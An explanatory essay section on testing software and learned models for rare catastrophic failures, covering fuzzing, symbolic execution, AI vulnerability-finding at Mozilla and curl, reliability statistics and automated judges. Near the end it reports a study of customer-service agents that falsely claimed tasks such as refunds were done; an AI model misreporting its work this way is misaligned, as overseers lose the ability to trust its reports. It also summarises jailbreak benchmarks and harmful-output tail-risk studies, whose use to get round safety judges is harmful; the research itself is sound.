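### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Purely random inputs seldom test much of a program, because most programs reject malformed data in their first few lines. Modern fuzzers address this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches.

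Coverage-guided fuzzing works in a loop. The fuzzer takes an input from its collection, changes a few bytes at random and runs the program. If the run takes a branch that no earlier run has taken, the fuzzer adds the new input to the collection. Otherwise it discards the input.

Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with a certain four bytes, and compares them one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess at all four is right about once in 256^4, or 4.3 billion, tries. A fuzzer that tracks coverage can find the bytes one at a time. A file with the right first byte reaches the second comparison, which no earlier file had reached, so the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. Each byte takes about 256 tries on average, so all four take about 1,000. A real fuzzer needs more because it wastes many tries changing other bytes, but it still needs far fewer than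 4.3 billion.

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, has no direct equivalent for a neural network. An ordinary network puts every input through the same multiplications, so a single test runs all of it. DeepXplore, a testing tool introduced in 2017, instead counts how many neurons (the network's intermediate values) the tests activate, and looks for inputs that activate new ones. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that raising this count produced tests that found fewer failures and used less natural inputs.

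Coverage can miss failures in ordinary programs too, because it records that a line ran, not whether the line works for every value. One normal radar reading is enough to run the braking program's division and comparison, and the faulty reading of 9,999 goes through the same lines. A fuzzer guided by coverage therefore won't keep inputs for being closer to 9,999. Even if it tried 9,999 by chance, the program wouldn't crash, so the tester would need some other way to recognise the failure. Mozilla, which has fuzzed Firefox for years, says some parts of the browser are much harder to fuzz than others, which leaves the coverage uneven.

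### Solving for the input

Some conditions give a fuzzer no sign that it is getting closer to meeting them. Suppose the radar can send the braking program a maintenance code, which is a 32-bit whole number. The program multiplies the code by 5, adds 12, and turns off the brakes for a workshop test if the result is 61,728,402. Only one of the 4.3 billion possible codes does this. Failed attempts all look the same, so the fuzzer can only guess, and at 1,000 random codes a second it would need about 50 days on average to find the right one.

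Symbolic execution avoids the guessing. The tool runs the program with an unknown, x, in place of the code, and keeps track of what the program does to it. When it reaches the branch, it writes down the condition for going each way. The condition for turning off the brakes is

5x + 12 = 61,728,402.

The tool passes this to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver subtracts 12, divides by 5 and returns x = 12,345,678 at once. The tester runs the program with that code and sees the brakes go off. If the path passes through several branches, the tool collects all their conditions and the solver searches for an input that meets every one. If no such input exists, that path doesn't need testing.

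This may be the strongest argument for source code when the failure is rare and catastrophic. Random testing takes longer when the dangerous code is one in 4.3 billion, but the solver does not, because someone wrote the condition as a line of the program. A network that had learned to ignore obstacles whenever a particular pattern appeared in the image would contain no such line.

This is difficult because each independent branch can double the number of paths. Thirty branches can produce about a billion paths, and loops add more. Some conditions are also too hard to solve, such as those that depend on a cryptographic function designed to be irreversible. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) nonetheless used a symbolic execution tool called KLEE to find serious bugs in standard Unix utilities, including three that people had missed for more than 15 years. Those utilities are small, and on large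 programs testers often explore mostly with a fuzzer and use a solver for the branches the fuzzer can't get past.

### Gradients for ordinary programs

Testers no longer have to construct slopes for ordinary code by hand, because a fuzzer called Angora (Chen and Chen, 2018) does it automatically. In the maintenance code example, if the current guess is 12,345,000, the program computes 61,725,012, which is 3,390 short of the value that turns off the brakes. Raising the guess by 1 reduces the shortfall by 5, so raising it by 678 should remove the shortfall, and this gives the correct code, 12,345,678.

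Angora also tracks which bytes of the input affect each condition. If only four bytes matter, it can estimate the slope with a few extra runs, however long the file is. This weakens the claim that only networks offer a gradient, although Angora still has to estimate a new slope for each condition. A cryptographic function has no useful slope, because a guess that is almost right produces a result no closer to the target than any other guess does.

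NEUZZ, a 2019 fuzzer, borrows more directly from machine learning. Its developers trained a small neural network to imitate a program by predicting which branches a given file would reach, then used the network's gradient to choose which bytes to change. They reported large gains over other fuzzers. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and did not reproduce the gains. Angora's more limited use of slopes is therefore better evidence than NEUZZ that gradients can help with ordinary code.

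### AI systems that test their own guesses

The best human security researchers find bugs that fuzzers miss, mainly by reasoning through the source code. This is slow, and few people can do it well. Mozilla had been trying to automate it for several years, at first by having language models read risky code and report what looked wrong, but the models raised too many false alarms to be practical. In 2026 Mozilla and others had much more success with AI agents that also write and run a test for each suspected bug. If the test fails to produce the predicted fault, the agent drops or revises the idea.

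Carlini and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a simple version of this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a hypothesis, ran the program to check it, and repeated this as needed. To keep many copies from finding the same bug, the researchers assigned each copy a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the researchers started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets raw data from the internet may get a 5.

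They also ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Two earlier Claude models each produced around 250 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Developers had already fixed all the known faults in those ten programs.

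A thousand-run search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let someone crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the fair figure is the cost of the whole search because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

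Their example from FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, shows more about the limits of fuzzing. Security researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that they have written papers on how to do it. Mythos Preview found a flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. The flaw appears only when a certain count within one video frame is thousands of times higher than normal. Fuzzers probably missed it because random changes would almost never push the count that high, and getting closer wouldn't increase the code coverage that guides them. Someone reading the code can instead compare the largest count the program allows with the space it sets aside to store it. The flaw wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would find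 it hard to exploit.

Firefox offers the best before-and-after comparison. Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, when Mozilla was using an earlier Claude model, and to 423 in April. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the April bugs in its first evaluation, and outside researchers reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third (about 37 bugs) with older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla rated 180 of the first 271 as high severity, meaning an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

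The new method builds on fuzzing rather than replacing it. Mozilla ran its agents on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, which could already start the browser, feed it a test and detect a crash. The method can also work without readable source. Carlini and colleagues had success with programs for which they had only the executable file, which makes Belrose's comparison between weights and a huge executable less favourable to weights than it was in 2023.

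### Whether the bugs run out

Mozilla's claim that defects are finite is almost certainly true of any one version of a program. But programmers keep changing programs, so what matters is whether testers find faults faster than programmers add them. Suppose programmers introduce a new flaws each month and testers find a fraction f of those present. If there are S flaws at the start of one month, the number at the start of the next is

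S_next = (1 − f) × S + a,

which settles at S = a/f. With 20 new flaws a month and testers who find 10% of the total, the program ends up with 200 flaws, and the testers find 20 a month. Now give them a tool that finds half. They find 100 in the first month, then 60, 40, 30 and 25, and eventually 20 again. The monthly number of fixes is back where it started, although the program now has 40 flaws instead of 200. A burst of fixes is what one would expect from a better tool, and only the decline afterwards would indicate that the old flaws were running out.

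The discovery of bugs in curl has appeared to slow more than once. After a review of 809 issues from two AI tools confirmed about 15% of them, Stenberg wrote of diminishing returns in his *Daniel's week* email of October 17, 2025, and suggested that the easy fixes were mostly done. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines for the project and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. Stenberg thought that new bugs were slowly getting harder to find, but added, "We have not reached the end of this yet."

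He was right. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that later that month the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release and was receiving more than one security report a day. The number had reached 18 by the June release, and Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, notes that one had been in the code since the early 2000s. In August another Mythos scan found nothing. The security company AISLE then ran its own system on curl and filed 29 reports, six of which curl's team confirmed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, reports that the October release fixed 22 more.

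One of those 22 was the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023. It was a memory error that, in rare circumstances, a malicious server could have used to run its own code on the user's machine, though Stenberg considered a crash much more likely. The May report had stated that the scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so either the scan missed this one or programmers added it during the summer. For a tester concerned with catastrophic failures, this flaw matters more than the other 80 that the curl project confirmed in 2026.

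The next large scan, in November, reported 45 vulnerabilities. Curl's team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The team had begun to apply a stricter standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, partly because Stenberg and the other maintainers were struggling with the volume of reports, so the apparent further decline may be partly due to that change. Many of the new reports describe combinations of options that users are unlikely to try. Stenberg calls the number of such combinations "almost infinite", which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's hope of finding every defect, unless engineers stop counting the harmless ones.

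Firefox hasn't run out of vulnerabilities to fix either. Mozilla fixed 76 in an update in late September 2026 (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). Firefox 159 fixed 167 in late October (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), of which 108 were rated high severity and none critical (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). Firefox 160 fixed 99 two weeks later (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026), and Firefox 161 fixed 110 two weeks after that. The two November releases together fixed 209, about half the April figure but at least seven times the number in a typical month of 2025.

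These counts are hard to compare over time because Mozilla has changed how it reports bugs. Published vulnerabilities are listed as CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue, and Mozilla used to put many bugs it had found itself under a single entry. In Firefox 150, three entries covered 316 bugs. Mozilla (2026) still grouped bugs in its security advisory for Firefox 154 in August. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that the company now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. Judged only by the number of entries, Firefox would seem to have suddenly become much worse. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to publish the vulnerabilities they discover themselves. The April total of 423 counted individual bugs, so it is a fairer match for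 the autumn figures, but Firefox also moved to more frequent releases in September, which spreads the fixes over more updates.

Comparing curl's one flaw in May with Firefox's 167 in October is even less useful. Firefox is a far larger program, and the curl figure comes from a single scan, while Mozilla searches continuously. The projects also use different standards. Curl's team asks whether each problem could realistically harm anyone, while Mozilla assumes certain kinds of memory error are exploitable and rates them high severity without trying to build an attack.

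The age of the flaws that testers find would be a better test of Mozilla's claim. If the flaws found in each new release were mostly introduced recently, testers would be catching up with programmers. The 25-year-old bug in curl and the 15-year-old one in Firefox show that at least some old flaws remained in 2026, but neither project has published enough dates to show a trend. A narrower part of the claim has better support. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Stenberg reports that AI tools find new instances of familiar mistakes rather than new kinds of mistake.

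That could change if programs become harder to understand. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that as AI does more of the development, code may become too complex for people to understand, and bugs could then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla advises keeping critical software such as browsers and operating systems understandable to people, which would mean rejecting some AI-written code even when it passes every test.

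## The case that testing can certify neither

Some engineers and researchers argue that no practical amount of testing, of either learned models or hand-written software, can show that the rarest and worst failures are rare enough. For such failures, they reject the assumption in the two previous arguments that enough testing of the right kind would justify trusting a system with people's lives. They argue that designers therefore have to make sure that a software failure can't turn into a catastrophe.

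### A billion hours without a failure

The argument developed from work on aircraft safety. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss American guidance that set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in airliners. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The guidance excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the figure came from a risk analysis, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

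By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail once in ten billion hours on average, which is 1.14 million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

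Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Cheaper computing has weakened this part of the argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system, but by their formula a million simulated copies would cut the expected testing time to 1.14 years, provided that dangerous situations came up as often in the simulator as in real use. They also noted that systems that make few decisions can be tested faster. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a single machine needs only 1.3 years,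 but this doesn't help with a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second.

### Versions that fail together

Engineers make hardware more reliable by installing spares, but a spare copy of a program has the same bugs as the original. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, each pair fails together with probability 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−12, and there are three pairs, so the vote goes wrong on about 3 × 10^−12 of inputs. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million, and if the failures were independent, they could calculate the vote's much lower rate without having to measure it.

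*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

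Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

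Programs can fail together more often than independence would imply, even if their programmers don't copy each other or make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one in a million. But on a hard input both fail with probability 1/10 × 1/10, so they actually fail together on one input in 10,000, 100 times as often.

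In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

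Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. About a third of the groups still failed, and those groups averaged 416 failures per million tests. If three programs each failed that often but independently, their vote would be wrong only about once in two million tests.

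Testers also can't establish, at the level that matters, that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, roughly a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Neural networks have a similar problem, because an image altered to fool one network often fools another with different weights.

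### More time in use than in testing

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, made a related argument about learned models in 2018. He argued that developers will probably miss some failures however hard they search during adversarial training. If finding the Nth kind of failure took 2^N seconds, a year of searching on one machine (about 31.5 million seconds) would be enough to find the 24th kind, which takes 16.8 million seconds, but not the 25th, which takes 33.6 million.

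If the developers then release the model and a thousand machines run it for a year, the machines run for a total of 31.5 billion seconds, which is enough to reach the 34th kind. A thousand times as much running time adds only ten kinds of failure, because 2^10 is about 1,000. But testers had no warning of any of the ten, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Some could also happen often. If the Nth kind occurs once per 2^N seconds of use, the 25th would occur about 940 times during that year and the 34th about twice, unless someone stepped in.

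Christiano's formula is only an illustration, but real faults vary enormously in how often they appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Language models also have a long tail of rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models and used an automated judge to grade the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

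Christiano left open the possibility of reliable guarantees. He distinguished blunders in unfamiliar situations from failures in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. He thought it was neither possible nor necessary to eliminate every blunder, but hoped researchers could rule out the second kind of failure by combining adversarial training with proofs and tools for inspecting a model's internal computation.

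### Parts that each work as specified

Leveson later argued that even certifying every component would not show that a system is safe, because accidents often arise from interactions between components that each work as specified. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who operate it.

Suppose a car has a washer that sprays the camera for two seconds whenever the picture is dirty, and a braking program that ignores the camera while the washer is running. If a lorry ahead brakes on a wet road and throws up spray, the washer starts, and the program ignores the camera just when the car needs to stop. Both components work as designed, so testing either one against its own specification would find nothing wrong.

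This objection applies to both kinds of system, but it weakens the case for hand-written software more, because that case relies heavily on testing modules separately. Knight and Leveson had already pointed out that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components. Their experiment could not show such faults because its longest program had only 1,004 lines.

A tester can run the whole car instead of its parts, and would find the washer problem if a test included the lorry and the spray. But someone has to think of that combination, or the search has to find it, and the number of combinations grows with every component engineers add.

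### Limiting what a failure can do

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to be almost perfect. British nuclear guidelines of the time allowed designers to assume, at best, that safety-critical software fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. By the 3/n rule, testers can check such a claim with about 30,000 failure-free trials. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years and the shutdown system fails one time in 10,000, an uncontrolled emergency should occur about once in 100,000 years. The estimate holds only if the trials resemble real emergencies, and it is easier to justify when the shutdown system is simple and separate from the software that runs the reactor.

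Running different versions of a program is also more useful for detecting errors than for choosing an answer by vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected the computer that controlled the slats and flaps, and the crew landed safely using backup procedures. Neither arrangement detects an error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

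The same approach suits learned models, because the barrier around a network doesn't have to be another network. A delivery robot whose motor can't exceed walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone, however badly its network steers. But many systems have no safe state to fall back on. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and nobody can recall dangerous instructions once a chatbot has given them to a user. A filter could block those instructions first, but recognising them may take another learned model, which testers would also have to assess.

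Regulators have partly accepted that they can't rely on measured failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini quote an aviation standard that set no numerical limit for software errors because its drafters didn't trust the available methods of estimating them. The drafters asked for good engineering practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider this insufficient, since a well-run project can still produce a dangerous program. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by statistical testing.

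### Ways round the arithmetic

Testers don't have to search at random. In Christiano's example, a search 3,100 times as efficient as random testing, like the one for the simulated humanoids, would reach the 36th kind of failure in a year, while the thousand machines in use would reach the 34th. But a million machines in use would reach the 44th, so use would again reveal kinds of failure that testing had missed. The more efficient search also helps only with the kinds of failure it can find.

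Directed search finds failures in both kinds of system, but it is more useful for measuring failure rates in learned models. Angell and colleagues could estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 sampled answers. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request can change the probability by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

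In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases from as few as 200 runs. Their method raises a threshold in stages, as Parulekar and Liu's does, but it varies the prompts and needs no access to the model's internals. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

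Ordinary software rarely provides the graded score that such staged methods need. An engineer can load a bridge beyond normal traffic and infer that it will carry lighter loads, but, as Littlewood and Strigini note, software fails on particular combinations of events, not because some measurable stress is too high. So although a directed search of hand-written code may find the fatal combination very quickly, a search that finds nothing doesn't yield a failure rate.

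Proof avoids sampling, and this reply is stronger for hand-written software. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend formal proof for life-critical systems but argue that it is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proof might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where it already did. They also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may omit something important. A proof about the car's washer would not cover the lorry's spray unless someone had included the spray in the description.

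Testers can also count evidence from before the test, such as the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what a clean run should mean to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give even odds that the system will survive the next thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion hours take a billion hours of failure-free testing. A tester who starts with a favourable opinion of the system needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion. In one example, a tester sees no failures in a thousand hours and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The tester must already have put that chance at 46% before the test.

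A good development record can't easily justify such a strong opinion. By similar reasoning, a team whose last eight products all met the required standard has a 90% chance of meeting it with the ninth. Confirming that the first eight met it would require using them for a very long time. Some software is extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers could learn this only by operating them for years.

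Evidence about an old version is most useful for judging a new one when the two differ little and engineers understand how the changed part affects the rest. Hand-written software can meet these conditions if its designers keep it simple and change it slowly. Retraining a neural network can change weights throughout the network, so the old version's record is weaker evidence about the new one.

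## How a tester recognises a catastrophic failure

Calculations of how many trials a system needs assume that the tester can tell which trials ended in failure. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automatic oracle, a person has to decide whether the observed behaviour is correct. A fuzzer or a gradient search can produce millions of results overnight, far more than people can read, so the usefulness of an automated search depends on how accurately its oracle labels the results.

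### An oracle for memory errors

Testers of hand-written software have an almost perfect way to detect one class of fault, illegal memory access. A program that writes past the end of an array may run normally for hours because it happens to overwrite something unimportant, so a tester who only watches for crashes can miss the error. AddressSanitizer, a tool that Google engineers built for C and C++ programs, stops the program at the moment of the illegal access.

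*AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes how the tool of the same name checks a program's use of memory. The compiler inserts a check before the program's reads and writes. The check consults a separate table, the shadow memory, which holds one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. A shadow value of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a value k between 1 and 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative value means it may use none. The tool leaves a forbidden strip, or redzone, around each block of memory. When the program releases a block, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and delays its reuse, so that a late access hits forbidden memory instead of new data.

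Suppose a program reserves ten bytes at addresses 1,000 to 1,009. Dividing an address by eight and dropping the remainder gives the number of its entry in the table. Entry 125 covers addresses 1,000 to 1,007 and holds 0. Entry 126 covers 1,008 to 1,015 and holds 2, because only the first two of those bytes belong to the block. If the program tries to write an eleventh byte, at address 1,010, the check fails because that is the third byte covered by entry 126 and only the first two are allowed. The program then stops and prints a report.

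The tool misses some errors, such as an access so far beyond the end of a block that it lands inside another valid block, or an access to a released block that has since been reused. But once the engineers had fixed a few early problems, it raised no false alarms. An access outside every valid block is wrong in any program, so the tool needs no information about what a browser or a video player is supposed to do.

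This helps to explain a result from early 2026, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 found a memory error in Firefox after twenty minutes, and three researchers at Anthropic checked it by hand. By the time they had reported it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each one. They eventually sent 112 reports, and Carlini and colleagues say that every one was a real bug. The model may have proposed many other faults that did not exist, but AddressSanitizer filtered those out before anyone at Mozilla had to read about them.

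Not every real bug is dangerous. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 of the 112 as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. The other 90 included assertion failures, in which a program stops because a condition its programmers wrote into the code doesn't hold. People still have to judge how much harm a bug could do, and curl's maintainers often disagreed with the assessments from the tools that reported bugs in curl.

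### Wrong answers without a crash

Many serious faults in code never trigger this kind of alarm. Carlini and colleagues found several web applications in which a stranger could become an administrator without logging in. A program with this fault uses only its own memory and finishes normally, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect. The researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm such findings with anything like the certainty they have for memory errors.

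Business rules pose the same problem. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes software in which each medical rule can pass, fail, give a warning or not apply. For a randomly generated record, all four outcomes look normal, so a tester has to work through the rule to know which is right. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) adds that there may be no single right answer, because two engineers can disagree about what a program should do.

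The requirement may also be wrong. At 25 metres per second, the braking program's two-second rule leaves 50 metres to stop. On a dry road, a car that slows by 7 metres per second each second stops in about 45 metres. On a wet road it may slow by only 5, so it needs 62.5 metres and hits the obstacle. The code meets its specification, so comparing the two will not reveal the fault.

### Comparing runs when nobody knows the answer

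Testers can sometimes find a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In differential testing, they give the same input to two programs that should agree, and investigate any disagreement. This would work for the medical rules if a second program implemented the same standard. But it misses any mistake that both programs share, so two braking programs that use the two-second rule will agree even when that rule leads to a collision. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, notes that an independently developed program is a stronger reference than several versions generated by the same AI model.

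Metamorphic testing runs one program on related inputs and compares the outputs. For example, a tester can take a simulated drive in which the car brakes, replace the radar reading with 9,999, the code for "no reading", and run the simulation again. Losing information shouldn't make the car less likely to brake, so if it no longer brakes, the program has a fault. This test exposes the error in the braking program without the tester having to calculate the correct moment to brake.

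The tester does have to think of a suitable relation, and a program can satisfy it while giving wrong answers. Mughal and Bilal use leap years as an example of a simple oracle. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so adding 400 to a year should never change the answer. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 wrongly classifies both 1900 and 2300 as leap years, but it passes the test because the two answers match.

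### What testers use for learned models

When a network controls a machine, the best way to recognise a failure is often to check for a physical event, such as a fall or a collision. Uesato and colleagues could count these automatically, and the same check would work if hand-written code controlled the machine. The check can also expose a mistaken requirement. For example, a simulated car that follows the two-second rule on a wet road will crash, provided the simulator models wet roads correctly. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) warns that for many other tasks, such as those of a surveillance drone, it can be extremely hard to decide whether the behaviour meets the requirements.

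Testers of image classifiers have an oracle in the form of a metamorphic relation, the rule that a change too small to see shouldn't change an image's label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a typical limit of 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel. The rule applies only to slight variations of images that someone has already labelled, so testers can't use it to judge the label of an entirely new scene.

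Rando and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't carry over to harmful text. With images, the tester has to limit how much the picture changes, because turning a cat into a dog also changes the correct label and so isn't an attack. Instructions for making a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the tester has to consider every possible prompt. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so someone has to interpret it for each answer.

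People can recognise catastrophic failures, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had 50 people score how AI models behaved in difficult scenarios, and two raters came within one point of each other 85.8% of the time. Some judgements also require expertise. Rando and colleagues note that a layperson can't easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

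Testers therefore often use a second language model as a judge. They measure the judge's accuracy against human labels, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this measures agreement with the labellers, who may be wrong.

### How accurate the judges are

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 records of AI agents attempting tasks on a phone. Two to four people judged whether each attempt had succeeded and discussed any disagreements. The main comparison tested 30 combinations of judging method and model, and the best matched the final human label 90.9% of the time. Pairs of human annotators had agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, so the best judge was about as reliable as one human annotator.

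A precise list of criteria helps. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which also tests phone agents, a judge given such a list agreed with human labels on 95.7% of individual criteria. That check covered only 100 attempts, each labelled by one person.

Judges do much worse when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that, for example, said they had issued a refund when the database had no record of it. The measure was how often a judge would pick out the false report of success from a pair containing one false and one true report, so guessing would score 50%. None of the five judge models scored above 65%, even with the full task specification. They tended to take confident closing words as evidence that the agent had finished the job. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of such conversations scored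 83% on tasks it hadn't seen.

Attacks make judging harder still. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that language models gave to harmful requests, mostly under attack. Four specialised automated safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The test was harsh because it included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But a stress tester would have to sort through those same flagged answers.

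Most of the judges in these studies were well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores probably understate what a tester could achieve now. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) tried several combinations of judges on answers to adversarial prompts and chose the one with the best balance of errors. That combination still missed 16.4% of the hazardous answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

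### Ten million transcripts

Even a far better judge raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a developer collects 10 million transcripts of a model at work, and one in a million contains a catastrophic failure. A judge that catches 90% of true failures will find 9 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless transcripts, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be genuine.

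In general, if p is the share of transcripts that contain a failure, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, then

genuine share of alarms = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate f would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million. AddressSanitizer's f is essentially zero, so an alarm means that a memory error has occurred, no matter how rare such errors become.

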